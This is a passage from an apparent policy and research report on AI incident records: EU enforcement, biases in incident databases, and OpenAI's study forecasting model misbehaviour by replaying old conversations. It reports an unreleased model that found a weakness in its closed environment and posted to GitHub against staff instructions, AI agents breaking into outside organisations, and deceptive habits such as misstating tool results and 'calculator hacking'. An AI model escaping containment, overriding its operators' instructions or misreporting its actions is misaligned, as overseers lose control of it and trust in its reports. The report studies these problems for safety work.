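| SB 53 | No explicit duty | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |
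| RAISE Act | No explicit duty | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027 |
| OECD framework | A common format for records | None | Voluntary |

### Enforcement since August 2026

Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures since 2 August 2026. She argues that access alone may not be enough, because developers still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these choices as decisions.

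The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their duties on systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

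The best public evidence of a developer's compliance concerns reporting. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, from September, reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in but filed no formal report on the wiki hijacking or on an incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts.

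Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That reading is at least arguable for RubyGems, because if no attack succeeded, the event was at most a near miss, which the Code does not require developers to report separately. But the case would still be useful to anyone testing a similar agent, and it became public only because outsiders found it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

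In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, says both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. The Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

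*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later also asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response. The answers could show whether an incident leads to a new entry on a developer's risk map, but the Commission has not published them. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

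The Act may not apply to these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' break-ins happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act covers such failures. Developers that follow the Code are expected to assess risks throughout development, including before release, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope. If those experts are right, the reporting duty would not cover many failures of unreleased models.

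## What is missing from the incident record

Regulators will keep most of the reports they receive confidential, so the public record will still depend mainly on the press. Critics consider this record too incomplete to set priorities for testing. Whether they are right depends more on which harms are missing than on how many. For example, a record that missed nine in ten harms of every kind would still rank the kinds correctly by frequency.

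### Where a harm can drop out

Suppose a support bot at a phone company in Bulgaria runs on a language model and tells a customer she owes a nonexistent cancellation fee, which she pays. Before a developer can find this case in the AI Incident Database (AIID), someone has to notice that the fee was wrong, realise that the error came from software, and get the story published. Someone then has to submit the article, and the editors have to index it, ideally with the name of the model.

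If half of such cases got past each of these five steps, about 3% would reach the end (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). If 80% got past each step, about 33% would. Moderate differences at every step can make one kind of harm ten times as visible as another.

Many harms never enter the record because nobody notices them. The Bulgarian customer may believe the bot. Atherton's list for mid-2026 includes an allegation that Eightfold AI's hiring tools secretly scored job applicants for employers. Applicants who don't know about a score can hardly complain that it was unfair.

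Other harms never form a single event. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* discusses Incident 348, in which YouTube's recommendations allegedly showed videos about election fraud mostly to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any one viewer was harmed, and the effect is visible only across many users. The editors index such cases but find them the hardest to analyse and compare. Harms can be difficult to define as incidents even when the victims are identifiable. In the Netherlands, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families who received childcare benefits. The database has one entry for the whole case, although nobody can say exactly when the faulty part of the system came into use, or when the harm ended, since some of the children went into foster care.

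Company disclosures do little to fill this gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. By their next regular filing, companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The filings are meant for investors, and a harm spread thinly across the public rarely costs the company money.

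It can also be hard to connect a harm with AI. The Bulgarian customer may think an employee wrote to her. Even when everyone knows a system was involved, it can be impossible to tell whether the harm would have happened without it. Incident 1552 concerns a Tesla's fatal crash into a home in Texas, and the only link to AI in its title is that the driver reportedly said a driver-assistance mode was on.

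### Dependence on the press and on English

Even after someone notices a harm and traces it to AI, it enters a news-based database only if a journalist finds it interesting enough to report. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, write that these databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse ones. Cursor's invented login policy probably reached Fortune because the customers were programmers who compared their experiences in public. Journalists would be much less likely to report a wrong fee on a Bulgarian phone bill.

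The AIID's editors tested this in 2026 by looking for cases they had missed. Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in Southeastern Europe, and Atherton's roundup of the 109 incidents added between February and April includes at least ten from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. Eight involve fake endorsements of medical products, often with the face of a well-known local doctor. Several dated from 2024, and one, a manipulated video of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić, from 2023. These cases were already public, but in places where the editors didn't usually look.

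At least 15 of the next 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, largely because of Atherton's later search of its press. Nobody has searched most other countries in the same way, and such a search can only find cases that a journalist or fact-checker has already written up.

The OECD's monitor depends less on individual editors. However, the OECD says the monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and that software will probably misclassify later articles as a separate event. A lawsuit usually comes months after the harm, so one death can easily appear twice.

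### Why companies keep quiet

The people who understand a failure best usually work for the company responsible, and they have good reason not to write down what they know. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that a frank internal account of a harm is just what a plaintiff's lawyer would want. In March 2026 a jury held Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome. Many companies do collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as a harm. But companies and governments have not formed the network for sharing incident data that McGregor hoped for in 2018.

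The available figures fit this explanation. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, companies reported only 33 (1.7%) in their own SEC filings. This is a narrow measure, since a company can admit a fault elsewhere, as Cursor's co-founder did on Reddit. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) gives a broader one. In 2023 the AIID's editors began to record public responses from AI developers and the organisations that use their systems. Only 5.8% of the incidents added since then had such a response.

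### Submission, indexing and the name of the model

Few people submit reports to the AIID regularly. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of submitters had each contributed hundreds of reports, and that the most active were current or former editors. The database therefore depends heavily on what a few people read. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes years of curation by hand on a tight budget, with hosting costs now rising.

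Some incidents are added to the record long after they happen. Incident 1476, a wrongful arrest in Maryland that followed a facial recognition lead, happened in June 2021, and the editors added it almost five years later. The summer roundup also left out several notable incidents involving AI agents from late July 2026 because the editors had not yet processed them. Those recent cases may be the most informative ones for a developer about to release an agent.

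Even an indexed case may not identify the model. The AI Incident Database has a page for incidents involving unknown generative AI tools, such as a deepfake video showing Guernsey's chief minister promoting a fake investment. The victims and the police see the video, but not the program that produced it. An article about the Bulgarian fee would name the phone company, and perhaps the firm that sold it the bot, but probably not the model. The model's developer would then have no easy way to learn that its product was involved.

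### Missing causes, uncertain labels and false attributions

The most common criticism of the AIID is that press reports contain too little technical detail to help developers avoid the same mistake. Richards and colleagues accept this, but cite an exception. In 2022 Macrae studied the crash in which a self-driving car first killed a pedestrian, and identified 24 sources of risk, some technical and others organisational or cultural. Macrae could do this because official accident investigators had published their findings. Hardly any incidents involving language models have had a comparable investigation.

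Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, describe incident databases as recording what an observer can see, such as the sector and the location, but not the underlying factors. They call the first kind of information "phenotypical" and the second "genotypical". To identify the underlying factors, an analyst may need the system's inputs and outputs, its training data and a history of changes to it. Sometimes not even the developer has these. *Lessons for Editors* points out that customers can customise a model and that logs may be inadequate, corrupted or destroyed, so gaps would remain even if the law required companies to report.

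In one of the AIID's classification schemes, annotators mark each technical cause as either known or potential. They had applied the scheme to 188 incidents when the database held just over 750.

The reliability of the other labels depends on what they describe. Allmendinger and colleagues had two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, sort incidents into 24 types of risk. The models' chance-corrected agreement was between 0.88 and 0.90. Two models from the same company may make the same mistakes, but Opus also agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents. Labels that require more judgement are less stable. The two reviewers who barely agreed on severity for MIT reached an agreement of 0.56 on each incident's risk level under the EU's AI Act. On that question, four of the eight language models in the study agreed with the reviewers' consensus less often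 than chance. This small study suggests that counts by type of harm are safer to use than rankings by severity.

The record also contains events that may not belong there. Many titles in Atherton's list include the words "purportedly AI-generated" because nobody has established whether AI made the image or video. AI tools are unreliable for checking this. In March 2026 Grok reportedly called a genuine video of Benjamin Netanyahu a deepfake, and Gemini and Grok reportedly attributed a real photograph of graves in the Iranian city of Minab to unrelated disasters. A reporter who trusted such an answer could report an AI incident that never happened.

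The OECD does not independently verify the articles in its monitor. In one entry, the software classified an event as an incident even though its written justification described the information about job losses as "unverified and anonymous".

### Why a rising count may not mean rising risk

TIME reported in January 2026 that reports of malicious actors using AI had risen eightfold since 2022. It would be easy to conclude that AI had become eight times as dangerous in this respect. But the number of recorded cases is the product of three things:

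recorded cases = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

If use triples, harm per use halves and the share of harms recorded doubles, the number of recorded harms triples, even though each use has become safer. Mengesha and colleagues call the amount of use "exposure". Nearly all statistics on AI incidents lack this denominator.

They tried to supply it for one kind of harm: US conversations in which a user seeks support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encourages the idea or fails to discourage it. They started with OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to their estimate of all American chatbot users and multiplied the result by the share of undesired responses. They used OpenAI's tests to estimate this share at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and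 September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Relevant conversations (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share of conversations with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

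By these estimates, a given conversation became almost half as likely to go wrong, but the total number of bad responses grew from 2.4 million to four million because many more people were using chatbots. Someone who looked only at the databases would conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous for people in distress. Both the rate and the total matter for a risk map, since a larger number of bad responses is worse even if the newer models are better.

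The estimates are rough. OpenAI measured undesired responses in especially challenging conversations, so the 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The calculation also assumes that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, although companion apps popular with teenagers may well be worse. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of two, their simulation gave a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per use had fallen, and a 10% probability that both had risen. In the remaining cases, the trend was too unclear to classify.

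The entries are also hard to count because an entry does not always correspond to one case. Of the AIID's 12 matches for 2025, six were cases of individual people, three were reports on safety tests, and three were general accounts, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association. The OECD monitor's 77 matches shrank to three individual cases after the researchers removed duplicates and general accounts. One entry, Incident 1585, covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake.

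### Shares of news coverage

One way to allow for growing attention is to look at shares instead of totals. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts the stories in the monitor into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. It finds that some shares increased, some rose and fell intermittently, and some declined. Its subjects include synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health.

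Shares remove the effect of overall growth, but they always add up to 100%, so one theme's share can fall merely because another's has risen. If the press runs 20 privacy stories out of 100 one year and 20 out of 200 the next because deepfake stories have multiplied, privacy's share halves. A developer who then moved privacy down the risk map would be responding to the increase in deepfake stories.

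The OECD also compares incidents with all news about AI. At a conference in January, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but that their proportion of AI-related news events was stable. On the monitor's website, the OECD (2025) notes that the proportion has fallen. Much of the growth in incidents may therefore come from growing coverage of AI in general. But the amount of news coverage is a poor measure of how much people use AI, such as how many ask a chatbot for medical advice.

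Incident counts for self-driving cars can be divided by miles driven. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, uses them to show how incidents per mile can fall while the number of cars on the road grows. Developers keep most of the comparable figures for language models in private records. For deliberate attacks, such figures may not exist, because attackers do not announce their attempts and most failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams and concluded that they could not classify the trend in either.

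Late entries also distort trends, because the most recent months always seem to have fewer incidents than they did. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) corrects for this with nowcasting, which epidemiologists use to estimate how many recent cases have yet to be reported. It also adjusts for exposure, but its results still describe reporting patterns, not the true rate of incidents.

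### How unequal reporting can reverse a ranking

To find out which of two harms is more common, a developer could divide the number of recorded cases of each harm by the share of its cases that get recorded.

| Harm | Recorded cases | Share recorded | Implied events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake scams | 40 | 50% | 80 |
| Unfair rejections of job applicants | 10 | 5% | 200 |

The scams have four times as many entries, but the rejections are two and a half times as common. With this ratio of entries, rejections are the more common harm whenever a rejection is less than a quarter as likely as a scam to be recorded.

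The same reasoning applies to real entries. Atherton put 27 of the incidents added between May and July 2026 in a group for scams, impersonation and fraud, and five in a group for economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms. The second kind of harm would actually be more common if it were less than about a fifth as likely to be recorded as the first (5/27 ≈ 0.19). That is quite plausible, because people usually notice when they lose their savings but not when a hiring program gives them a low score. The counts themselves are also uncertain, because the groups reflect what the editors happened to be researching.

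Medical researchers have measured this kind of distortion. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) re-examines cases of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among American military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded rates were 0.57 cases a year per 100,000 people for those sent to the Gulf and 0.38 for those who were not. Correcting for missed cases raised the rates to 0.76 and 0.44. The records had missed about a quarter of the cases among those sent to the Gulf and about a seventh among the others, so the correction increased the ratio between the two rates from 1.5 to 1.7.

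### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

The correction in the ALS study came from comparing overlapping lists of cases, a method that biologists first used to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose one incident database has 300 entries, another has 200, and 120 incidents appear in both. The first database contains 120 of the second one's 200 incidents, or 60%. If it is equally good at finding incidents in general, its 300 entries are 60% of the total, which must therefore be 500:

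total ≈ (300 × 200) / 120 = 500

Between them, the databases contain 300 + 200 − 120 = 380 different incidents, so about 120 are missing from both.

This works only if an incident's presence in one database does not make it more likely to be in the other. Incident databases violate this condition because they draw on the same newspapers. For example, if 2,000 incidents happened and the press covered 500, one database might include 60% of the covered incidents and the other, independently, 40%. They would have 300 and 200 entries, with 120 in common. The formula would then give 500, which is the number of incidents the press covered and leaves out the other 1,500.

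The estimate can be too low even for incidents reported in the press, because both databases are more likely to include big stories than small ones, which increases their overlap and lowers the estimate. If they had shared only 60 incidents, the estimate would have been 1,000.

Poor matching, by contrast, inflates the estimate. If an analyst recognises only 80 of the 120 shared incidents, it rises to 750. This is a real risk because *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) finds that the AIID and AIAAIC have different scopes and organise their data differently.

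Nobody appears to have published an estimate of this kind for AI incidents. The closest work is probably *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), which applies the method to AI agent actions missing from logs, but only with synthetic data.

The overlap between two databases allows a crude estimate of the total number of incidents, including those missing from both. By the summer of 2026, the AIID had about 1,700 entries and AIAAIC about 2,000. After merging duplicates, Allmendinger and colleagues counted 2,872 different incidents across the two. That would mean about 830 in common and an estimated total of roughly 4,100. But when they added the OECD's monitor, the count rose to 9,001, more than twice the estimate.

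The overlap of 830 is probably too high, because the researchers also left out incidents from before 2016. Even with half that overlap, the formula would give only about 8,200. The monitor may still contain some duplicates, and it covers stories that would not qualify for the other two. But the comparison suggests that the two hand-edited databases tend to include the same incidents, and that an estimate based on them alone would be far too low.

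A better estimate would need a source that does not depend on the press, such as court files, insurance claims or complaints to a consumer agency. Estimating each kind of harm separately would also help. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) does both for deaths at sea, by combining several reporting systems and dividing the incidents into groups. Harms that none of the sources could record would still be missing from the estimate, however good the statistics.

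### Ways to fill the gaps

Each proposed remedy would help with some gaps, but a few would make others worse. Searches like Atherton's add real cases, but they make comparisons between countries less reliable until every country has been searched with the same effort. The OECD plans to accept open submissions and to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. Court rulings would be especially useful because they often establish what happened and depend less on a journalist's interest.

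Turri and Dzombak recommend anonymous reporting, citing the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States, which has received over a million confidential reports from pilots, mechanics and flight attendants. A similar system for AI would let employees, who might well know the cause of a failure, report it without being identified. It would not reveal harms that employees had failed to notice.

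McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This should make the company's own products safer, but nobody else would learn from it. For governments, McGregor recommends starting with security incidents, because officials already have ways of sharing information about them and companies object less. But this would make the record more lopsided, with good coverage of attacks on AI systems and little more than today on chatbots that give dangerous advice.

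More money would let the AIID's editors index more cases. The database's operators are looking for sponsors among companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services, and offer them direct input into its development. These sponsors could reasonably ask for better coverage of the harms their business customers worry about, which are not always the most damaging.

Individual cases will never give an adequate record of some harms. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and platform data for harms that are very common, such as sexual deepfakes, or too private for people to report, such as conversations about suicide.

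### What a biased record can still show

Defenders of the public record can concede nearly all of this, because one real case is enough for the argument from precedent. The videos of fake doctors in Bulgaria would be no better a precedent if the database had listed every such video in the world.

False attribution is a more serious problem for this defence than missing data. A single anonymous account of job losses does not show that AI caused any. Several reports together are much stronger evidence. If each of five reports had a 30% chance of wrongly blaming AI, and the errors were independent, the chance that all five were wrong would be about 0.2%. Five articles that repeat the same original story count as one report, so a developer should check where the reports came from before relying on their number.

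Richards and colleagues defend the AIID on different grounds, as a record of how companies, victims and lawmakers respond to incidents. They found, for example, that many incidents involving large technology companies drew little or no formal response, while deepfakes by unknown makers led to some of the strongest demands for new laws. A developer can learn from this which harms the public will not tolerate, but not how often its model will cause them.

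The critics are right that the number of entries should not decide the order of testing, because it depends on visibility as much as on harm. A low number is also better evidence of safety for some harms than for others. If a robotaxi service had operated in a large city for years without a reported collision, that would be fairly good evidence of safety, since crashes leave witnesses, damage and police reports. But the absence of any entry about invented cancellation fees is very weak evidence that models don't invent them, because most people who paid one would never know it was invented.

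## How well one model's failures predict the next model's

Even a complete incident record would only describe models that people already use. A new model may have lost some of its predecessor's faults and gained others, so the developer has to judge which old failures are still worth testing for. OpenAI has published the best evidence on how well old failures predict new ones, from successive versions of the models behind ChatGPT. There is very little evidence on whether failures in one company's models predict failures in another's.

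### What two models can have in common

Two models can resemble each other in several ways, and each kind of similarity matters for different harms.

| What the models share | Harms most likely to carry over | A change that would weaken the link |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage and training | Habits such as flattery, invented facts or false progress reports | A different base model, or a corrected training fault |
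| Capability | Harms that take skill, such as breaking into a server | A more capable or more persistent candidate |
| Tools | Deleted files, leaked passwords, messages sent by mistake | No access to files or accounts |
| Safeguards | Harmful requests that slip past the same filter | A release without that filter |
| Users | Scams, or bad advice to people in distress | A move from programmers to the general public |
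| Setting | Invented company rules, wrong prices | A move from customer support to medical advice |

A harm often depends on more than one factor. An agent that misuses a password needs access to it, enough skill to find it, and a tendency to act without asking. A successor with the same training but no access to files cannot repeat the failure. This is another reason to distrust incident-matching tools that add up shared features into one score.

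Evidence from one model is the most reliable guide to a related model when the two are almost the same. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, OpenAI says it generally treats GPT-5.5's results as strong proxies for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model with extra computing power for each question. But OpenAI tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computing power could materially change the risk.

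Greater capability can produce a new harm even when the task and the company stay the same. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the unreleased model that had disproved the geometry conjecture worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, found one, and posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had found no weakness and given up on that step.

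A list of past harms would have contained nothing about this. But the earlier models' abandoned attempts were a useful warning because they suggested what a more persistent model might do. Developers searching their logs for precedents should therefore include a model's failed attempts.

Safeguards can give a model a better record than it would have without them. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of its responses might break the company's rules on harassment. It expected a lower rate in actual use because other safeguards would stop some of those responses. A business that used the same model with weaker safeguards could not rely on ChatGPT's record.

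### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI published a study of how well it could forecast a new model's misbehaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a method with five steps:

1. Staff take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
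2. The candidate model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Graders count how often each known or newly discovered kind occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders count misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model, and staff compare the results with the forecast.

To run this deployment simulation, or replay, the developer needs to know what people asked earlier models but does not need a record of what went wrong. The replayed conversations still contain the old model's earlier replies, and only the last reply is new.

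The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" version, which reasons before it answers. The main results apply to ordinary chats, because the researchers left out the coding tool Codex and other companies' products built on the models. They also excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

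The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve content that OpenAI does not allow, such as hate, help with violent crime, and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as making up facts, misstating what a tool returned, or claiming first-hand experience of the physical world, but they also include reasoning that describes the situation as a test. GPT-5 Thinking graded all 20.

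The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. It then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The April forecasts were therefore blind, but too late to help anyone decide whether to release the model.

Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler predictors. One was the previous model's rate, assuming no change. The other was a set of "Challenging Prompts", real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI already used these for system cards and release decisions, but they covered only nine of the 20 categories. They are the study's closest equivalent to tests based on past incidents, because they were selected for past failures.

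### Which predictor did best

Knowing whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common helps in deciding whether to release a model. Across three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), the rate of misbehaviour in one of those nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the past-failure prompts did so in seven. Including smaller changes, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the past-failure prompts in 16.

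Past failures can give a misleading forecast, as they did for help with violent crime. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe responses to the past-failure prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, which suggested that the new model was worse. In real use, the rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses, and replay had predicted a fall. A new model can evidently do worse on old hard cases while doing better on the requests people usually make.

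The gap of 12 to seven is partly due to extremism, which accounts for three of the past-failure prompts' six misses. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts could not predict a change in either direction. On the other ten cases, replay had a small lead, with nine correct predictions to the past-failure prompts' seven.

Predicting the actual rate is harder. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared replay with each alternative and counted the categories in which replay's estimate was closer to the actual rate.

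| Replay compared with | All categories | Rate changed at least 1.5 times | Rate changed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model's rate | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |
| Past-failure prompts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |

Replay did not beat the previous rate overall. The test of the average difference gave p = 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to replay about two-thirds of the time. Some individual categories show why the result was so even (rates are per 100,000 responses).

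| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Hiding uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

GPT-5.4 misstated tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. A developer that relied on GPT-5.2's rate would have missed the increase, while the replay forecast was almost exact. For hidden uncertainty, GPT-5.2's rate was a nearly perfect forecast and the replay forecast was a false alarm.

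The scoring rule gives more weight to errors in common misbehaviours, so the comparison depends heavily on a few categories. Replay scored worse than the previous rate on average, but it would have scored better if the team had left out made-up facts, and the gap would have been much wider without misstated tool results. These results therefore don't establish which method is better in general.

The researchers also found two mistakes after seeing the results. They had registered GPT-5.2's rate for made-up facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and had miscalculated the forecasts from the past-failure prompts. Correcting these made replay look worse. The p-value for its comparison with the previous rate rose from 0.20 to 0.66, and it beat the past-failure prompts in six of nine cases instead of eight. Williams and colleagues report both sets of figures and say readers should not treat the remaining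 advantage over the prompts (p = 0.047) as confirmed.

The comparison with the prompts is also a little unfair, because the team had to convert test scores into forecasts by fitting a line for each category through just three earlier models. For example, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

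OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, which would mean a forecast of 15 or about 6.7 when the true rate is 10. Forecast and actual rates also correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but this is partly because some misbehaviours are always common and others always rare. GPT-5.4 made up facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, so even a crude forecast would get much of the ranking right.

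The results support using the old rates as a starting point for a close successor. Nine of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and for those the old rate was usually the better forecast. But using the old rate as the forecast can never predict a change, and a developer most needs to know about large changes before release.

Developers don't know before release which categories will be stable, so they can't use the old rate for those and replay for the rest. But they can compare the two forecasts and investigate the categories where they are far apart. In this study, those would have been misstated tool results, made-up facts and calculator hacking. The rate of misstated tool results really did change, and replay measured the change well. Replay's forecasts for the other two were badly wrong, but both rates did rise.

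Past-failure prompts are better suited to checking whether an old failure is still possible. A single failure by the candidate model shows that it is, which is enough for the argument from precedent. The share of these prompts the model fails is a poor guide to how often users will see the failure.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 had a fault that OpenAI had not seen before and called "calculator hacking". The model sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator and then behaved as if it had searched for the answer. Calculator hacking made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release. OpenAI blames a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool, according to a passage from its blog quoted by the forum user Jayjader.

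The bug was new, so no incident database or log of earlier models could have contained this failure, and it is hard to imagine anyone writing a risk scenario about it. Yet ordinary requests could trigger it. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1 continue conversations that people had held with GPT-5, and the failure appeared. They conclude that their automated audit would have found it before release.

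This is encouraging but limited evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. The audit was retrospective, and calculator hacking was relatively common. It was also the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT conversations across these releases, so they couldn't test the audit on anything else.

An audit of the real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. The team calculated that any failure occurring in at least 0.003% of conversations would almost certainly appear at least ten times in 700,000, and assumed that the audit would catch any kind of failure that appeared that often. If the audit can miss a subtle form of deception even after ten examples, a new failure could occur in more than 0.003% of conversations and remain unknown.

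Calculator hacking fell to 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses in GPT-5.2. Replay predicted a further drop to 1.7 in GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been closer, though still too low by a factor of about three.

At this point, the record of past failures was a better guide than the replay forecast. Anyone with GPT-5.1's record would have known that calculator hacking was possible and kept testing for it. A developer that set its priorities by the forecast would have given calculator hacking lower priority just before it tripled. Replay was most useful earlier, before the failure had been recorded.

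### Why the forecasts were wrong

A forecast can fail because the replay differs technically from real use, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite responses in its own real conversations, so any gap between the new responses and the originals had to come from the replay setup. They then isolated the effect of the change in conversations by comparing these results with GPT-5.4's responses in the older GPT-5.2 conversations.

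The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the setup. With a perfect setup, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was generating the replayed responses with different software from the software that serves real users, and they have since changed this. It seems plausible that a failure involving a browser tool would be especially sensitive to such differences.

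This makes the 21-fold error weaker evidence that one model's failures are a poor guide to the next model's. People's conversations with GPT-5.2 were a fairly good substitute for their conversations with GPT-5.4, at least in the same product and only months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming this would hold after a big change in a model's abilities. For instance, if a candidate is the first version that can make payments, the old conversations will contain few requests to pay for anything.

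The age of the conversations also matters. For the typical category, rates varied more over the weeks one model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation. The researchers sampled from long periods and now think the most recent conversations would have been better. Because rates vary over time, a developer using the previous model's rate should check which weeks it comes from.

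Williams and colleagues used the same graders for the forecasts and the real conversations, so a grading error that affects both would not show up as a bad forecast. If a grader missed half of all lies, the forecast and measured rates would both be half the true value and would still match. For deceptive behaviour, the graders also read the model's private reasoning, so they would become less reliable if future models wrote down less of it.

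Removing personal details from conversations may also cause errors. When OpenAI used replay before releasing GPT-5.5, it found an apparent rise in made-up facts but thought the removal might be producing false positives. It called the whole process "still experimental" and said some of the estimates had significant biases.

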